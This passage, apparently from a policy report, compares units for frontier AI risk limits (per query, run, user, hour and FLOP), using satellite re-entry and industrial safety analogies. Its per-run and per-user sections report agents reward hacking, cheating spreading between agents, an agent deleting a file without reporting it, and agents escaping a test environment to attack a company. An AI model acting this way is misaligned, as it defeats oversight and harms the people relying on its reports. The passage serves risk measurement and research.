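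Requiring approval before use is difficult when it comes to testing, because a realistic test is itself a kind of use. Evaluators learn more about an agent when it has real tools and a live connection, but these also allow it to do harm. A limit per deployment should therefore treat an evaluation programme as a deployment, with its own setting and safeguards.

Deployments of a model with downloadable weights can't be counted, because anyone can copy the weights, change them and run them on a private computer, where the developer can neither see nor stop their use. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described a bill in 2025 that would have counted an open-source release as a deployment. This would give regulators one event to regulate, but a single release may lead to any number of uses. Under the Code, the duty to secure a model against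 theft ends once its weights are public. Regulators can apply limits to such models no later than the decision to release them.

### One launch, one satellite

Spaceflight tests how a limit per event works when the number of events grows. Regulators limit expected casualties, the average number of people an event would injure or kill. The American limit is 10^-4 for each rocket launch. Since 2001, a government guideline has set the same limit for each spacecraft disposed of by letting it fall back to Earth. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses commercial satellites, has made that limit binding for each satellite.

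A company can get one licence for many launches, but the FAA applies its public safety limits to each launch separately, so "the number of launches does not matter", according to its report to Congress, *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023). The environmental review of the same licence considers the launches together.

This mattered little when few objects came down. A hundred re-entries a year, each exactly at the limit, would on average injure or kill one person a century, and ten thousand would injure or kill one person a year. Satellite numbers are now growing fast because companies are building constellations, large groups of satellites that provide services such as internet access. GAO's *Large Constellations of Satellites* (2022) reported almost 5,500 active satellites in spring 2022 and cited an estimate that 58,000 more would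 be launched by 2030.

For its report, the FAA hired the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research centre, to estimate the total. The centre assumed that the 12 large constellations proposed by March 2021 would all be operating in 2035. Expected casualties on the ground would rise from 0.072 in 2021 to 0.61 in 2035, or roughly one person every two years. (The FAA also presents 0.61 as a 61% chance of a death, but it is an average. If casualties are independent, the chance of at least one in the year is about 46%.)

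The FAA expects around 10,000 satellites a year to re-enter by then, so the average risk is about 6 × 10^-5 per satellite. Every satellite could comply with the 10^-4 limit while the yearly total grew more than eightfold. Spread over nearly nine billion people, the same total is a risk of about one in 15 billion per person per year, which few people would think worth regulating. The FAA considers the risk to an individual the better measure for casualties this rare. But Congress had asked about the growth in satellites, and only the yearly total clearly shows that growth.

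SpaceX, which operates the Starlink constellation, called on the FAA to correct the report, SpaceNews reported. Starlink accounted for over 85% of the projected risk because the Aerospace Corporation assessed that each satellite could leave three pieces of debris weighing 300 grams. SpaceX maintains that its satellites burn up completely, and the FCC had accepted this. The FAA acknowledged that the rise in risk would be minimal if SpaceX was right. Without Starlink's share, the projection for 2035 falls to about 0.09, not far above the 2021 level. The Aerospace Corporation replied that it was reviewing the data with SpaceX and others, but that even a little debris adds up over thousands of satellites (Geo News, 2023).

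SpaceX's objection is serious because the headline number depends mostly on one disputed assumption about one design. Under a limit per satellite, however, a Starlink satellite would probably comply on these averages whether it left three pieces of debris or none, so nobody would have much reason to find out which is right. Under a limit on the yearly total, the answer could decide whether the constellation was acceptable. Approving AI models one at a time could also leave little reason to resolve such disputes, since an error too small to matter for any one model may matter a great deal for all of them together.

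Some guidance covers a constellation's combined casualty risk. Since 2019, the government guideline has called for operators of large constellations to limit this risk, but it gives no number. An industry group, the Space Safety Coalition, recommends keeping each spacecraft below 10^-4 and also evaluating the risk of the whole system each year. But in 2023 the FCC still regulated satellites one by one. The FAA said it would need a new rule to cover the cumulative risk and would not pursue one if the FCC acted first. The United States still appears to have no binding limit on this combined risk.

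When the FCC asked for comments, companies that had or planned large constellations preferred a limit per spacecraft, and other commenters preferred a cumulative one. Each side favoured the limit that would burden it less. The FAA also saw practical obstacles to a yearly budget. Regulators would have to decide whether to give the budget to the first applicants or divide it equally, and whether to count a satellite in the year it launches or the year it falls. The FAA also could not count every satellite, because its authority does not cover launches that foreign companies carry out abroad, even when the satellites are American. If an operator launched 50 satellites from the United States and 50 on foreign rockets abroad, the agency might be able to assess only the 50 launched from the United States.

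## Limits per query and per user

With a limit per query, the total risk allowed rises with use, because each extra request adds a small allowance. Limits per model and per deployment don't account for how much people use an AI system. A limit per query is also the easiest to compare with test results, because developers' servers already log requests, a grader can mark each answer as good or bad, and testers can collect thousands of answers before a model's release.

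The security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It includes rates of this kind, such as the chance that an attack seeking help with chemical weapons gets past a model's safeguards in one attempt. That chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

As with the copyright benchmark, these rates apply only to hostile queries. If one query in a million were an attack of this kind (an illustrative figure), a rate of 1.4% per attempt would mean 1.4 × 10^-8 dangerous answers per query. Some of the tests also spread an attack over several messages, so one attempt can include several queries.

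### What a clean test can show

Suppose testers send n queries and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the queries are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. Testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below p once n is large enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. These approximations give what statisticians call the rule of three. The last column below is for the larger illustrative developer, whose users send a trillion queries a year.

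| Limit per query | Failure-free queries needed | Time to collect them (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 3,000 | A tenth of a second |
| 10^-6 | 3 million | A minute and a half |
| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 26 hours |
| 10^-12 | 3 trillion | 3 years |
| 10^-16 | 3 × 10^16 | 30,000 years |

The bottom row is the limit per query that matched this developer's annual limit of one in ten thousand. A single failure during the test would raise the number of queries needed from 3/p to about 4.7/p. Someone also has to recognise each failure. A grader that raised one false alarm per billion answers would still produce 30 million false alarms over 3 × 10^16 queries.

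Counting failures can enforce a limit on rude answers or wrong medical advice, but not on catastrophes, which are too rare for this method. Testers can instead count a more frequent event that tends to come before the harm, such as a dangerous answer. They can also try to learn more from each test query than whether it passed.

### Forecasting failures that a test has not produced

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to get more information from each query. A model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can get a harmless answer on one try and a harmful one on the next. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour in question. If a query draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a test that asks it once will almost certainly miss the problem, but its elicitation probability still distinguishes it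 from a query that never draws a harmful answer.

They use these probabilities to define three measures of risk over n queries:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one query produces the behaviour when the model answers each of them once.

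Aggregate risk is the closest of these to a total limit, and it can be high when worst-query risk is low. If each of 90,000 queries had an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, worst-query risk would be 0.01% but aggregate risk would be over 99.9%. Jones and colleagues saw this pattern in their experiments, where a limit on the worst query would have missed the high aggregate risk.

The forecast concerns the riskiest queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries gives a fair idea of Q(100) and a rough one of Q(1,000), but it contains no direct information about Q(100,000). To get there, Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They then assume that the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that statistical theory predicts for extreme values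 under fairly general conditions. In the tail of that distribution,

ln(share of queries above a score) = a × score + b

This is a straight line in which a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds. Converting that score back to a probability gives Q(n).

Suppose, for illustration, that Q(100) is 10^-6 and Q(1,000) is 10^-4. The tenfold increase in n shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the formula each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third. That makes Q(10,000) about 10^-2.7, or one in 460, and Q(100,000) about 10^-1.8, or one in 60. The formula would therefore forecast a query that succeeds once in 60 tries, although hardly any query in the test succeeded more often than once in 10,000.

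To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results from separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. For aggregate risk, they went up to 500,000 queries by reusing some of them. They ran the main experiments on two Claude models from 2024 and the versions of those models before safety training. In further experiments on misaligned actions, such as a model choosing to gain power or avoid being switched off, they varied the instructions that set up the model as an assistant and asked it multiple-choice questions.

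The comparison method, a log-normal baseline, fits a bell curve to all the scores and extrapolates from it, so ordinary queries influence its forecast of extreme ones. The table gives errors in powers of ten, so an error of 2 means that a forecast was wrong by a factor of a hundred.

| Average error of the forecast, in powers of ten | Tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
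| Misuse, behaviour frequency, from 100 test queries | 0.84 | 3.31 |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency, from 1,000 test queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The tail method beat the baseline in every row, by the widest margin for behaviour frequency, where the baseline was typically wrong by a factor of 2,000 or more. Underestimates matter most for safety, and the tail method underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of the misuse forecasts, compared with 72% for the baseline.

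An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of these forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of those misses probably concerned tiny probabilities, because the average error in percentage points was under two. Such misses may not matter to a developer deciding whether a query will work once in ten tries or once in a hundred, but they would matter a great deal for a limit of 10^-16, which is itself a tiny probability.

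Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for useful content. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

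The method bases its whole forecast on ten scores, so chance differences between test sets can change it a lot. In the illustrative case, if Q(1,000) had been about three times lower, the forecast for Q(100,000) would have been almost six times lower. The test set may also be too small to reach the part of the tail where the straight line holds, and the method gives no margins of error for its forecasts.

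Jones and colleagues also assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. But real attackers change their approach when it fails, and customers find new uses for a model. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of about a thousand, except for some aggregate forecasts that started from 100 queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, since that is only somewhat further on a logarithmic scale. They may be right, but nobody can test this at a reasonable cost.

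Their suggestion to use the method after release seems more promising. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability in real traffic and forecast how much longer a deployment could run at low risk. These forecasts would extrapolate less far and use the queries that people actually send.

### When one request starts a run that lasts days

A rate per query is easy to interpret when a query is a question and its answer. But a user may also send one request that starts a three-day agent run, during which the software sends the model thousands more queries. The developer could count that run as one query or as thousands.

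Suppose a run has a 10^-12 chance of causing the harm and contains 1,000 queries. Its risk per query is 10^-15, ten times a limit of 10^-16. If the developer rewrites the software to do the same work in 10,000 shorter steps, the risk per query falls to the limit and the run complies, although it is just as dangerous. If only the user's request counts as a query, the run contains one query and its risk is 10,000 times the limit.

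Counting runs avoids this, and Gray Swan does so in its test of reward hacking. Reward hacking means cheating on a task by fooling whatever checks the result. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026 it was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further scores, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

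Such incidents are far from catastrophic, but an average rate per run doesn't show how they are distributed across scenarios. An average of 0.8% could mean that the agent cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A company whose work resembled that scenario would see the 20% rate. The margins of error are also wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the range is 1.2% to 7.8%.

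The chance of cheating in a run also depends on the run's length. If each task carries an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance of cheating at least once is 7.7% in a run of ten tasks and 55% in a run of a hundred. A limit of 1% per run would permit a run of one task and forbid the longer runs, even though the agent is equally likely to cheat on each task in all of them.

The risk per step may also rise as runs get longer. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks done either separately or in chains, using chain length as a proxy for run length. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that safety training may suppress cheating only while the model can still find an honest solution. In the same paper, simple changes to the environment that closed loopholes lowered the cheating rate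 by 5.7 percentage points, or 88%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. A rate per run therefore depends on the tasks and tools as well as the model.

Researchers do not always divide by the same set of runs either. The security company Dreadnode had 22 models attempt 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that 37.1% of successful runs under the basic instructions involved cheating. The models succeeded in 41.5% of runs including those with cheating, and in 26.1% without it, so successes by cheating made up about 15% of all runs. The paper contrasts the 37.1% with two earlier audits of the same kind of test, which found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. Part of the gap between 37.1% and 0.3% comes from the different denominators, but most of it must have another cause, such as stricter auditing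 or different models.

Agents that work together raise a further difficulty, because one run can change the next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If a fifth of the agents had a cheating neighbour, about 10% of all agents would cheat, five times the rate among those without one.

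Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents who saw it still cheated. On a new problem, 70% of agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. A developer that measured lone agents and multiplied by the number of runs could therefore badly underestimate how often a team would cheat. For teams, the whole joint task is probably a better unit than a single agent's run.

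### From failures per demand to failures per hour

Engineers who build safety equipment for factories had to decide long ago when to limit failures per request and when to limit them per hour. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, covers devices that shut a valve when pressure gets too high or stop a machine when someone opens its guard. Each event that calls on such a device is a demand. If demands come at most about once a year, the standard limits the probability of failure per demand. If they come more often, or the device works continuously, the standard limits the number of dangerous failures per hour.

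The standard has four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest. Intertek (2026), a testing company, lists the bands.

| Safety integrity level | Low demand: one failure in … | High or continuous demand: one dangerous failure in … |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 100 demands | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| 2 | 100 to 1,000 demands | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 demands | 10 million to 100 million hours |
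| 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 demands | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

A year has 8,760 hours, so one failure in 100 million hours is about 0.9 × 10^-4 failures per year. A device that fails once in 10,000 demands and faces one demand a year has 10^-4 failures per year. The two columns therefore allow nearly the same yearly risk at one demand a year, where the standard switches between them.

The reason for the switch is how equipment fails. A fire pump may sit broken for months without harming anyone, and it only matters whether it is broken on the day of the fire. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, contrast this with equipment in frequent or constant use, where a breakdown can lead directly to an accident. For that equipment, engineers want to know how often it breaks.

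Lundteigen and Rausand also question why the boundary should lie at one demand a year, and note that the measure per demand can still work somewhat above it. Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation And High* quotes a definition from IEC 61508 that also tied low demand to how often engineers test the device. IEC 61511, a related standard for the process industry, accepts either measure for devices with frequent demands and gives no guidance on which to use.

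This choice can change how strict the requirement looks. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*, consider a valve that releases gas to relieve pressure and has a mechanical backup. They allow one accident in 10,000 years, and their figures imply that the backup fails one time in 100, so the valve may fail to open at most once in 100 years. With two demands a year, that limit is one failure in 200 demands, which is level 2. With 20 demands a year, it is one in 2,000, which is level 3.

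Once in 100 years is once in 876,000 hours, which is level 1 regardless of the number of demands. So the same valve with the same tolerated accident rate can need level 1, 2 or 3, depending on the unit and the number of demands. At 20 demands, the measure per demand would also require about 36 inspections a year. Lundteigen and colleagues consider such frequent testing unrealistic, partly because it wears out the equipment.

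Applying this to AI requires deciding what counts as a demand. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), a guideline from the body that publishes these standards, equates the demand rate with the rate of events that would cause harm if the safety function did nothing, and notes that the function may operate more often. By analogy, a dangerous request is a demand on an AI model's safeguards, but a request for a recipe is not.

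If one in a billion of the illustrative developer's trillion queries is dangerous, its safeguards face 1,000 demands a year. That is far more than one a year, so the logic of IEC 61508 favours a limit per hour. The developer's annual limit of 10^-4 would become about 1.1 × 10^-8 per hour and would stay the same if queries increased tenfold.

The analogy with factory equipment extends only to how the limit is expressed. Factory equipment breaks at some point and engineers repair it, whereas a defect in a model's weights is present from the first hour and stays until someone retrains the model. The IEC guideline notes that its concept of failure does not apply to items consisting only of software. A limit per hour would keep the requirement from weakening as use grows, but hours without failure would be no easier to interpret than queries without failure.

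### Risk to a user

A limit per user may concern the risk to people from using an AI system, much as the nuclear health objectives concern the risk to someone living near a plant. For example, a chatbot may give a user bad advice about medicines. A limit per user may also concern the risk that a user creates for others. A user who gets help with a biological weapon mostly endangers people who never used the system.

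A user's risk depends mainly on how many queries they send. If each query has a 10^-6 chance of harming the user, someone who sends 1,000 queries has about a one in a thousand (10^-3) chance of being harmed. The chance is one in 50,000 for someone who sends 20 queries and about 2% for someone who sends 20,000. A developer could therefore meet a limit of 10^-3 for the average user while its heaviest users faced 20 times that risk. Whoever sets a per-user limit has to specify whether it covers the average user or nearly every user.

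These figures assume that one person's queries are independent, which is doubtful. People return to the same subjects, and a model that gets someone's situation wrong once may well do so again.

Data from ChatGPT show that rates per user and per message can differ widely. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often people show signs of distress or dependence, both per weekly active user and per message. The figures count signs of distress in conversations, not harm that ChatGPT caused, and none of this is catastrophic harm in the sense of a frontier AI risk limit.

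| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 |

The ratio in the middle row is unreliable because the two shares are defined differently. The share of users covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

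Psychosis and mania look seven times rarer per message than per user, at 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of weekly users. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the share of users into about 560,000 people a week, based on roughly 800 million weekly users. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, 0.01% is about 1.75 million messages a week, or roughly three for each affected person. If everyone sent twice as many messages about other things, the share of messages would fall by nearly half, but the number of people in distress would stay the same.

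Both estimates depend on software that detects rare events. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The messages in the top row are equally rare, at one in 10,000. A detector that found all of them but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others would report about 11 times the true number. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly and that its estimates may change as its methods improve.

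A single message can also be too small a unit to capture the risk. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, because parts of a model's safety training may degrade. The hundredth message may therefore carry more risk than the first, and an average per message would hide the difference. In its October 2025 post, OpenAI estimated that its newer models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI also describes work on recognising signals spread across many messages, none of which looks alarming alone. For harms like these, the conversation, or a person's use over several weeks, is a better unit than the query.

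### Risk that a user creates

A small number of people may account for nearly all the risk from misuse. The illustrative developer has 500 million users and a limit of 2 × 10^-13 per user per year. If one user in a million is dangerous and the rest pose no risk, the average reaches the limit when each of the 500 dangerous users has a 2 × 10^-7 chance per year of causing the catastrophe, which is a million times the per-user limit. The average is then a poor guide to the risk from any one user, and total risk depends on how many dangerous people use the system and how much help they get.

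The effect of growth on total risk depends on who the new users are. If the developer gains another 500 million users and none of them is dangerous, total risk stays the same and risk per user halves. But if dangerous people had been slower than others to adopt the system, the new users could more than double total risk. A fixed limit per user would allow total risk to double in either case.

There is little public evidence on how concentrated misuse is. The best available figures come from Gray Swan's red-teaming competitions, in which members of the public try to break models' safeguards for prizes. Gray Swan reports that 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. Only 1,179 participants (26%) ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each.

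If every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, a person who made 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The average participant made over 1,200, so nearly all should have succeeded if they had been equally skilled and persistent. Yet 74% did not, and the totals do not show whether they lacked skill or gave up after a few tries. Prize hunters are also a poor sample of criminals, and even less like ordinary users. Still, an average rate per attempt hides large differences between people.

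A rate per attempt can also make a determined attacker look less dangerous than they are. At 1.4% per attempt, GPT-6.2 Astra's score for chemical misuse, a hundred independent attempts would give a 76% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because some attackers would fail every time for lack of skill, while others would learn from each failure. Faisal reports Gray Swan's finding that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. A useful limit for persistent attackers would cap the chance that one person succeeds in, say, a month of trying. A developer could meet it partly by suspending people after repeated attempts, even though suspensions would barely change the rate per attempt.

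### Accounts, people and programs

A limit per user requires the developer to know who its users are, but the developer can mostly identify only accounts. A person with ten accounts would get ten allowances. An attacker also has another reason to use several accounts, because a suspicious pattern is harder to notice when each account sends only a few of the requests. If the developer suspends an account after five dangerous requests, a person with ten accounts can make about 50 of them.

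Shared accounts cause the opposite error. A company may give 10,000 employees access to a model through one account. If each employee makes 1,000 queries a year and each query carries a risk of 10^-16, the account's yearly risk is 10^-9, which is 5,000 times the limit of 2 × 10^-13 per user. Each employee's yearly risk is 10^-13, which is within the limit. A developer that enforced the limit by account would have to restrict a customer whose staff were behaving normally.

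The result also depends on which accounts are counted. A developer with 500 million people active each month might have a billion registered accounts. Dividing an annual risk of 10^-4 by the registered accounts gives 10^-13 per user, half the figure for active users. A limit should therefore specify who counts as an active user and over what period. Stricter identity checks would make the count more accurate but would reduce honest users' privacy somewhat and would not stop people from using stolen or borrowed identities.

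Programs make the definition harder still. One customer's software can send more queries in a day than a person could type in a lifetime, and an agent can start other agents that send their own queries. Faisal describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Under a limit per user, they might count as 1,200 users, one user (OpenAI), or none, because no customer was involved. The computation they used would be the same under all three definitions.

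## Limits per unit of compute

A risk limit per unit of compute would cap the probability of harm for each batch of operations, mainly the compute used to answer queries. Compute is a promising unit of exposure because the amount behind a task stays the same whether a regulator counts the agents that did it as 1,200 users or as one. Governments already use a model's training compute to decide whether extra duties apply, and developers have used increases in training compute to decide when to test again.

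### Training compute as a trigger for duties

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, which the developer can try to rebut. The European Commission can also designate a model below the line, or change the figure as algorithms and hardware improve. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety tests for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

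Koessler and colleagues think compute should be used only to trigger duties like these. They count risk limits and capability thresholds, but not compute thresholds, as risk acceptance criteria, meaning conditions under which an organisation accepts a risk. The advantage of compute is that a developer can forecast how much a training run will use before there is a model to test, so a regulator can use the forecast to choose which projects to watch.

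A crude measure does less damage as a filter for deciding which models to evaluate. If a harmless model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, its developer has to do some unnecessary evaluations and paperwork. If regulators used the same threshold to decide which models were acceptable, they would ban the harmless model and allow any dangerous one trained with less compute. A filter can still miss a small, dangerous model, which is one reason to let the Commission designate models below the threshold.

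### Testing intervals measured in compute

The first company safety frameworks scheduled tests by effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a developer doubles its training compute and new methods make each operation twice as productive, effective compute rises fourfold.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's policy, three months later, set the interval at twofold, and Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for sixfold. Over a hundredfold increase, a developer would test six times under OpenAI's interval, three times under Anthropic's and twice under Google DeepMind's. A longer interval lets a model improve more between tests, so the developer needs a wider safety margin below each dangerous capability.

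Compute alone could not determine when assessments were due, because developers also improve models after the main training run. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR, required a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic measured those improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for what they added. It promised to check "routinely" whether either condition applied. A critic in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, found that word too loose and wanted a full assessment at least every six months.

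OpenAI's second framework, also quoted in METR's comparison, covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Its examples, none of which mentions a multiple of compute, include every frontier model planned for release, important agents that OpenAI uses only internally, and a decision to release a model's weights.

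Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The July 2026 edition uses effective compute to help define a dangerous pace of progress. One of its warning signs is that AI capabilities advance twice as fast as they otherwise would, for reasons that plausibly include AI doing the research. In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double that rate of progress, it would grow ninefold twice in one year, an 81-fold increase.

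### The case for a risk limit per unit of compute

None of these laws and policies limits risk per unit of compute. If anyone has proposed such a limit for AI, regulators and the leading developers have not adopted it. Among the company policies in METR's comparison, xAI's sets a numerical limit per query. Before deployment, a system must answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted biology and chemistry queries in an internal test.

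The larger illustrative developer uses 10^27 FLOP a year to answer a trillion queries, an average of 10^15 FLOP per query. Its limit per unit of compute is 10^-7 per 10^24 FLOP. A short reply that takes 10^14 FLOP gets an allowance of 10^-17, while a three-day agent run that takes 10^19 FLOP gets 10^-12. Splitting the run into more steps would raise its allowance under a limit per query, but barely changes it under this limit.

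A limit per unit of compute also covers internal use. A developer that delays a release and runs the model heavily in-house uses as much compute as one that sells the same amount of work to customers. Splitting a product line into 48 versions or 1,000 fine-tuned copies does not add to the allowance unless it increases the total work done. But the limit treats all operations alike, so running a harmless chatbot adds as much allowance per FLOP as running an unreleased model with weak safeguards and access to the developer's own code.

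Compute is also easier to observe than queries or users. Large AI systems run in data centres full of specialised chips, and the companies that own the chips know how many they have and how busy they are. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, working at 40% of that speed, perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year, slightly more than the illustrative developer needs. If a developer rents its chips, a regulator could check the developer's figures against the chip owner's records.

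The 2023 order also used this approach, requiring reports on computing clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster could do the illustrative developer's whole year of work in about four months.

A meter at the data centre would measure how much computing was done but reveal little about its purpose. Distinguishing training from answering queries would require the developer's own logs or some way of inspecting the work. The FLOP is also a less uniform unit than it appears. Many AI chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer that switched to the shorter format could report about twice as many operations from the same chips and claim about twice the allowance. A limit would have to specify how to count operations in each format. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, much of the computing happens on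 machines that its meters do not cover.

### What efficiency does to the limit

The amount of compute needed to answer a query changes as developers improve their software, chips and models. The risk per FLOP changes with it:

risk per FLOP = risk per query × queries answered per FLOP

If efficiency gains triple the number of queries answered per FLOP and the risk per query is unchanged, the risk per FLOP triples. In the table, every query has a risk of 10^-16, and failures are independent.

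| Case (all figures illustrative) | Queries a year | Running compute, FLOP | Annual risk | Risk per 10^24 FLOP (limit 10^-7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 10^12 | 10^27 | 10^-4 | 10^-7 |
| Efficiency triples, queries unchanged | 10^12 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 10^-4 | 3 × 10^-7 |
| Efficiency triples, compute unchanged | 3 × 10^12 | 10^27 | 3 × 10^-4 | 3 × 10^-7 |
| Each query takes three times the compute | 10^12 | 3 × 10^27 | 10^-4 | 3.3 × 10^-8 |

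In the second row, the developer answers the same queries with the same annual risk as in year one, but it now exceeds the limit threefold because it has stopped wasting compute. To comply, it would have to make each query three times safer. In the third row, the developer uses its spare capacity to answer more queries, so the public faces three times the risk, but the developer exceeds the limit by the same factor as in the second row.

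A limit per FLOP is useful when a developer can't get more chips, as in the third row. Its total compute is then fixed, and so is the total risk that the limit allows. The stricter standard per query is also reasonable for harms that depend on how much work a fixed stock of chips can do. For example, an escaped agent on stolen computers could attempt three times as many attacks if each took a third of the compute.

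The last row is more troubling. The developer passes easily because each query uses more compute than before, perhaps because it sends requests for recipes to a needlessly large model. Compute is expensive, which discourages such waste, but a developer might pay for it to avoid having to close a profitable service. A model that reasons for ten times as long before answering also gets ten times the allowance, whether the extra reasoning makes its answer safer or more dangerous.

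A regulator could correct for efficiency gains by raising the limit per FLOP whenever the average query takes less compute. In year one, a limit of 10^-31 per FLOP times 10^15 FLOP per query gives 10^-16 per query. Keeping that product constant would remove the distortion, but it would also turn the rule into a limit per query. The regulator would again have to count queries, which measuring exposure in compute was meant to avoid.

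### Why a FLOP of training buys more than it used to

Training thresholds, by contrast, become more lenient as efficiency improves. Suppose training efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's example. An ability that takes 10^25 FLOP to produce today would take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years, well below the EU's threshold. If developers also use more compute each year, more models cross the threshold, including many that are no longer near the frontier.

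The size of this effect is hard to measure from outside, but *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives some idea of it. Patel and Han took one published model design and one public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better text had made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, developers in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the compute they needed in 2019 to reach the same scores.

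Their largest runs used a millionth of the EU's compute threshold, and the gains may differ at the threshold. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help more in larger training runs. In an example with made-up numbers, one technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25.

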